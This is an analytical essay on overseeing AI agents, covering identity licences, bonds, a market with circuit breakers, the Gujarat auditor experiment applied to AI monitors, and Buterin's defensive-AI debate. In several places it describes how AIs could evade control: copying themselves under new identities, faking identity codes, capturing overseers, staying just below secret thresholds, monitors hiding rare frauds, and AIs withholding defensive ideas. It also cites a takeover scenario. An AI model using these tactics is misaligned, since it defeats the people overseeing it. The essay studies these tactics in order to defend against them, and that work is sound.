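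Rivals also need lasting identities, which AIs can discard more easily than people can. An AI could copy its parameters to another machine and register the copy under a new name, so that any punishment falls on the old identity. A reader of Brin's blog objected that an AI that doesn't run on its own hardware isn't an individual in the way the scheme requires. The kernel ties an action to a registered machine, but it doesn't prove that the program responsible is the one that earned the reputation. Brin expects AIs to learn to fake identity codes, and he doubts that even a blockchain, a shared record designed to resist tampering, would stay secure against them.

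According to Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), Brin now wants every agent to have a unique digital licence. If the licence also named the agent's owner, victims could sue the owner, who could not escape the lawsuit by copying itself. But lasting identities make collusion easier, so Drexler prefers one-off decisions that other AIs can hardly observe.

The hardest condition to meet may be having a referee that the rivals cannot capture. Brin's WIRED essay rejects rule by a central agency, but he concedes in *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that "some entity" has to make the rules, because competitive systems quickly fail without them. He imagines a light-handed "overmind" that supervises the AIs while leaving them free to compete. He also warns that cheating oligarchs are a constant threat to markets and democracies. A cheating AI would have a strong reason to capture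 the overmind. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town, a dishonest host of the enforcement system protected its own agents and convicted innocent ones.

### A market with rules and penalties

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues supply much of the detail that Brin leaves out. They propose that agents trade in a market that connects to the open internet and real financial systems only through guarded channels. The market's rules form the first of four layers of defence. The others are minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring by people and machines, and outside institutions such as courts and insurers.

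Each agent, and any agent it created, would have an unforgeable identity tied to its legal owner. A tamper-proof log would record what agents did. Agents would pay for harm they caused to others. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with near-duplicates would pay a fee, because these make everyone's searches slower and less accurate. An agent that broke the rules could lose its credentials and the bond it had deposited.

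A bond deters fraud only if it is large enough. Suppose an agent's owner gains *G* from a successful fraud and nothing from one that an overseer catches, and the overseer catches a share *d* of frauds. The owner then loses money on average by cheating only if the bond *B* satisfies

*B* > *G*(1 − *d*)/*d*

To deter a fraud worth $10,000, the bond must exceed $90,000 if the overseer catches one fraud in ten, but only $10,000 if it catches half. Better monitoring would therefore let smaller firms take part. Bonds also work better than reputations against copying, because each new identity needs a new bond. But a bond is unlikely to deter an agent that expects to seize far more than it has deposited.

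Agents might also learn to stay just below any fixed limit, such as the rate of transactions that triggers a circuit breaker. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the triggers to be secret and to change over time, as in financial audits. But secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to tell whether the overseers treated everyone fairly. Many of these measures remain undeveloped.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

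The best controlled evidence on how to oversee auditors comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to measure its air and water pollution three times a year. The regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

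Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy with the state regulator. The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of these for a new system with four features:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work.
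3. Engineering colleges that never competed for these audits repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditors' readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system. The auditors of those plants did not know that their readings might be checked. The table compares the two systems. A reading counts as "just below the limit" if it was between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

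| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings of airborne particles just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Extra share of readings, for all pollutants, within the limit according to auditors but not colleges | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The new system therefore eliminated about 80% of false reports of compliance. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one. This means the reform made existing auditors more truthful and did not just attract more honest firms.

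Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator seldom threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities when they were slightly over the limit, but did so more than 70% of the time when they exceeded it tenfold. Truthful reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where plants expected someone to act on them. Likewise, OpenAI's early alarm before the Hugging Face attack achieved little because staff let the test continue.

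The researchers introduced the features together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the incentive mattered, but the researchers did not randomise the timing of this change. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results might weaken over time if the colleges began to collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

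### What the reforms would mean for regulatory AI

A developer that runs its own monitor has even more control than a plant in Gujarat had over its auditor. It can train the monitor, see the verdicts first and replace the monitor if it is too strict. Random assignment would take away some of this control, because an outside body would choose the monitor from an approved pool. The monitor would need access to the developer's private records, which is a security risk. It would also need time to learn what normal work looks like, so it might suit monitors to have assignments of more than a year, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for auditors who must first learn a client's books.

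Developers could pay for the monitors through a central fund. The fund would have to cover thorough work, which can be expensive, as METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was. A monitor with too small a budget might have to skip most of the evidence, like an auditor whose fee doesn't cover sampling.

Random re-checks would catch a monitor that lies often, but might miss one that lies rarely. If reviewers re-check 20% of its verdicts, a monitor that hides ten frauds has only an 11% chance of escaping detection. But if people can re-check only a thousand of the million decisions the imagined company's agents make each day, that chance rises to 99%. A monitor that waits to hide one especially valuable fraud is even less likely to be caught.

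Gujarat's colleges could also measure pollution with instruments, but no instrument measures whether an AI agent is being deceptive. The reviewer checking a monitor's work would often be another AI, which might have the same blind spots as the monitor. Planted frauds allow the monitor to be tested on cases where the right answer is known, as long as it cannot tell which cases were planted.

Unlike Brin's rewards for exposing wrongdoing, paying for accuracy would penalise false accusations as well as missed frauds. The payment would have to go to the monitor's supplier, which could then retrain or replace the monitor.

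These reforms would be most useful against dishonest companies. Gujarat's auditors already knew how to measure pollution, and the new system gave them a reason to report it truthfully. It could also give suppliers of monitors a reason to be truthful, but it would not enable a monitor to detect fraud that is beyond its capabilities.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that licensed auditors and insurers compete to certify agents. But if developers can choose their certifier, certifiers may compete by being lenient, as the auditors in the Gujarat experiment did. Insurers have more reason to be strict because they pay when an insured agent causes harm, although this incentive weakens when the damage could exceed what they can pay.

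### Can widely shared defences stop a hostile AI?

Bonds and audits work only while somebody can enforce them. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, considers what might happen if a hostile AI became stronger than any other. In the *AI 2027* scenario, an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world and kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases. Buterin objects that the scenario gives one AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. If the strongest AI can turn forests into factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest should be able to install air filters and sensors in people's buildings.

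Buterin suggests that cleaner air might reduce the spread of disease fourfold, rapid testing threefold and stronger immunity 1.5-fold. Together these would reduce it 18-fold, so a patient who would otherwise infect 15 people would infect fewer than one on average, and the disease would die out. Even imperfect defences might deter an AI that had a lot to lose from a failed attack. He expects software to become much safer if developers have the same AI tools for finding flaws as attackers, and he wants people to have personal AIs that warn them about manipulation.

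Buterin's argument has three preconditions. Local authorities that the hostile AI does not control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to hack all their defences at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody tries to resist. He calls his arguments speculative.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replies that nobody in the AI 2027 scenario, which he co-wrote, ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so a personal AI might not protect its user. The commenter abramdemski adds that AIs would design the defences, and that the best AIs in the scenario are allied with one another. Those AIs could fail to produce a crucial defence or produce a poor one. Even hundreds of competing AI companies might not solve this, because they would all train their models with similar methods and data.

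Tom Davidson, another commenter, suggests a test for such sabotage. A developer could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts make their own list. If the AI missed an excellent idea that the experts had found, that would suggest it was holding back, and the developer could train it not to. Kokotajlo doubts that a company's staff would agree on whether an omission was sinister, but accepts that the situation would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI. The test would also fail to detect an AI withholding ideas that the experts had not thought of.

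Buterin's case is more convincing for simple defences than for defensive AIs. People can measure whether an air filter removes particles, and an installed filter works whether or not any AI is loyal. An AI that advises people whom to trust, however, has to be trustworthy itself. People can also build simple defences before a hostile AI exists, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, doubts that they will prepare in time. He asks why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared.

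### When a guardian becomes a ruler

Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", partly because a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it to attack. Kokotajlo agrees that armour is better where practical, but points out that societies rely on police to deal with murderers because they can't give everyone body armour. He thinks it may be acceptable for weaker AIs to be misaligned, as long as the most powerful ones are aligned.

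Policing AIs would be at a disadvantage if they had to obey laws that hostile AIs could break. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Otto and SammyDMartin, 2025) describes five legal forms that a defensive AI could take. A private security AI could do little outside its clients' systems. A police AI could act throughout a country, but only once another AI had broken the law. An AI army or secret service could act abroad but might start a war. The most powerful form, an AI sovereign, would take over the functions of a state. The defender's own alignment becomes more important as its power increases.

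Otto and SammyDMartin also point out that an attacker may need to win in only one area, such as biological weapons or hacking. If defenders have a 90% chance of successfully defending each of five areas, and the outcomes are independent, they have only a 59% chance of defending all five. This creates pressure to give one guardian broad powers. But a guardian strong enough to stop every other AI has no rival that can stop it, so people would again depend on the alignment of a single system.

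The market that Tomašev and colleagues propose has a milder version of this problem. Its identity register and circuit breakers need some central control, and powerful people or AIs could capture them and turn them against everyone else. Tomašev and colleagues want governors who stay "accountable and incorruptible". They propose several independent overseers with the authority to intervene, but otherwise leave open how to achieve this.

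One way to divide that authority is to require any three of five overseers to agree before stopping an agent. An attacker would have to capture three overseers to order a wrongful stop or prevent a justified one. If each had an independent 10% chance of capture, the chance of losing at least three would be about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single overseer. But if all five ran on the same model and one attack could capture them all, the risk would be 10% again. Waiting for three votes would still slow the response to a real emergency.
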